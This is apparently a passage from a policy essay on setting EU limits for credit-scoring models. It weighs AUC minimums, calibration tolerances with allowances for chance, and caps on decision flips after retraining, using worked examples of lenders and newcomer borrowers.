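A bank that sets its own limit has a reason to set a low one. Suppose two banks use the same model, with an AUC of 0.70, but one promised at least 0.65 in its technical documentation and the other promised at least 0.75. Only the second bank has to explain a failure, although both treat applicants identically. After a few such cases, a sensible compliance officer would not promise 0.75.

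Financial authorities are also better placed than a general committee to choose a figure. They can compare defaults at many lenders and see what a good model achieves on car loans or mortgages. The EBA wants to keep the limits on changes to capital models after more than a decade, which suggests that a well-chosen number need not go out of date quickly. Small lenders could also follow a published limit instead of paying consultants to defend one of their own.

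There is also a democratic argument for having the Commission set the limits. A limit on a credit model is a choice about fairness, because it determines how many reliable borrowers a bank may refuse by mistake and whether newcomers may bear more of those mistakes than others. The Commission answers to Parliament and can adopt common specifications only after a vote by representatives of the member states, whereas nobody outside JTC 21 can read the minutes of its meetings.

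The choice of authority would affect the result because a bank supervisor might overlook wrongful refusals. The Commission could avoid this by setting the limit itself, using the EBA's data.

### The case against fixed limits

The same number can mean different things at different lenders. Suppose two lenders have perfect models, which estimate every applicant's true risk exactly.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
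|---|---|---|
| Risk of the safer half of applicants | 1% | 4% |
| Risk of the riskier half | 9% | 6% |
| Overall default rate | 5% | 5% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Lender B's AUC is much lower because its applicants are similar, so a model has less to distinguish them by. A legal minimum AUC of 0.65 would ban B's model even though nobody could build a better one from the same information.

Lender B could also pass without changing how it treats today's applicants. Its AUC would rise to 0.71 if it added to its test data 500 old loans to people with a 60% risk of default, whom it would now reject immediately. This is a common risk with fixed targets, and a supervisor who checked only the AUC would miss it.

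Limits on change can also do harm. Newcomers were a tenth of applicants to the model that overestimated their risk, so correcting it could change up to 10% of all decisions. A rule that allowed at most 5% of decisions to change could block that correction and keep the unfair model in use. Approvals have caused delays for capital models, which gives this concern some practical support.

These objections are convincing against a universal minimum AUC or a strict cap on flips, but much weaker against other measures. If any lender estimates a 5% default risk for a large group of borrowers, about 5% of them should default. No lender has a good reason to give the same applicant two different answers from the same data and the same version of its system.

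### What a usable limit would specify

"At most 10%" is useless to an auditor without further details. For Marta's scorecard, a limit on the accuracy of its probabilities would have to specify:

1. **The quantity**, such as the difference between actual and predicted defaults.
2. **The people**, such as everyone who received a car loan, with newcomers counted separately.
3. **The period**, such as loans made in one calendar year, each followed for twelve months.
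4. **The size of the permitted difference**, such as 10% of the predicted number.
5. **The allowance for chance**, since small groups vary more.
6. **The consequence** of exceeding the limit.

The allowance for chance is easy to forget, but it makes a large difference. Suppose a small bank lends to 1,000 newcomers a year and correctly estimates their average risk at 4.2%. It should expect 42 defaults, and the 10% limit would allow 38 to 46. Even if borrowers default independently of one another, chance alone would put the bank outside that range in almost half of years. A large bank that lends to 25,000 newcomers with an equally good model would hardly ever fall outside the 10% limit.

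The small bank needs a wider range of about 30 to 54 defaults, which a correct model would meet in 19 years out of 20. It could also pool five years of loans, which would narrow the permitted difference from about 30% to 13%. But then it might take five years to discover that its model treats newcomers unfairly. The limit would cover only people who got loans, so it would need to be combined with checks on refusals.

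Whether one limit can apply to every lender depends on the quantity.

| Quantity | One limit for all lenders? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Different decisions on the same file, with the same version | Yes, at or near zero | The applicant's data have not changed |
| Actual against predicted defaults | Yes, with an allowance for chance | A 5% risk means the same everywhere |
| AUC | No | It depends on who applies |
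| Decisions that flip after retraining | Only as a trigger for review | Some changes correct mistakes |
| Share of good payers refused, by group | Only after a political choice | Fairness measures can conflict |

The consequence should depend on the size of the breach, as it does for capital models. If defaults among newcomers fall just outside the permitted range, the bank could investigate and record what it found. If they fall far outside it, or outside it two years in a row, the bank could be required to tell the authority and send newcomers' applications to a loan officer until it has corrected the model. If the flip rate is above the trigger, the bank could be required to review a sample of the changed decisions before release, including decisions about people like Marta whose finances are the same as before.
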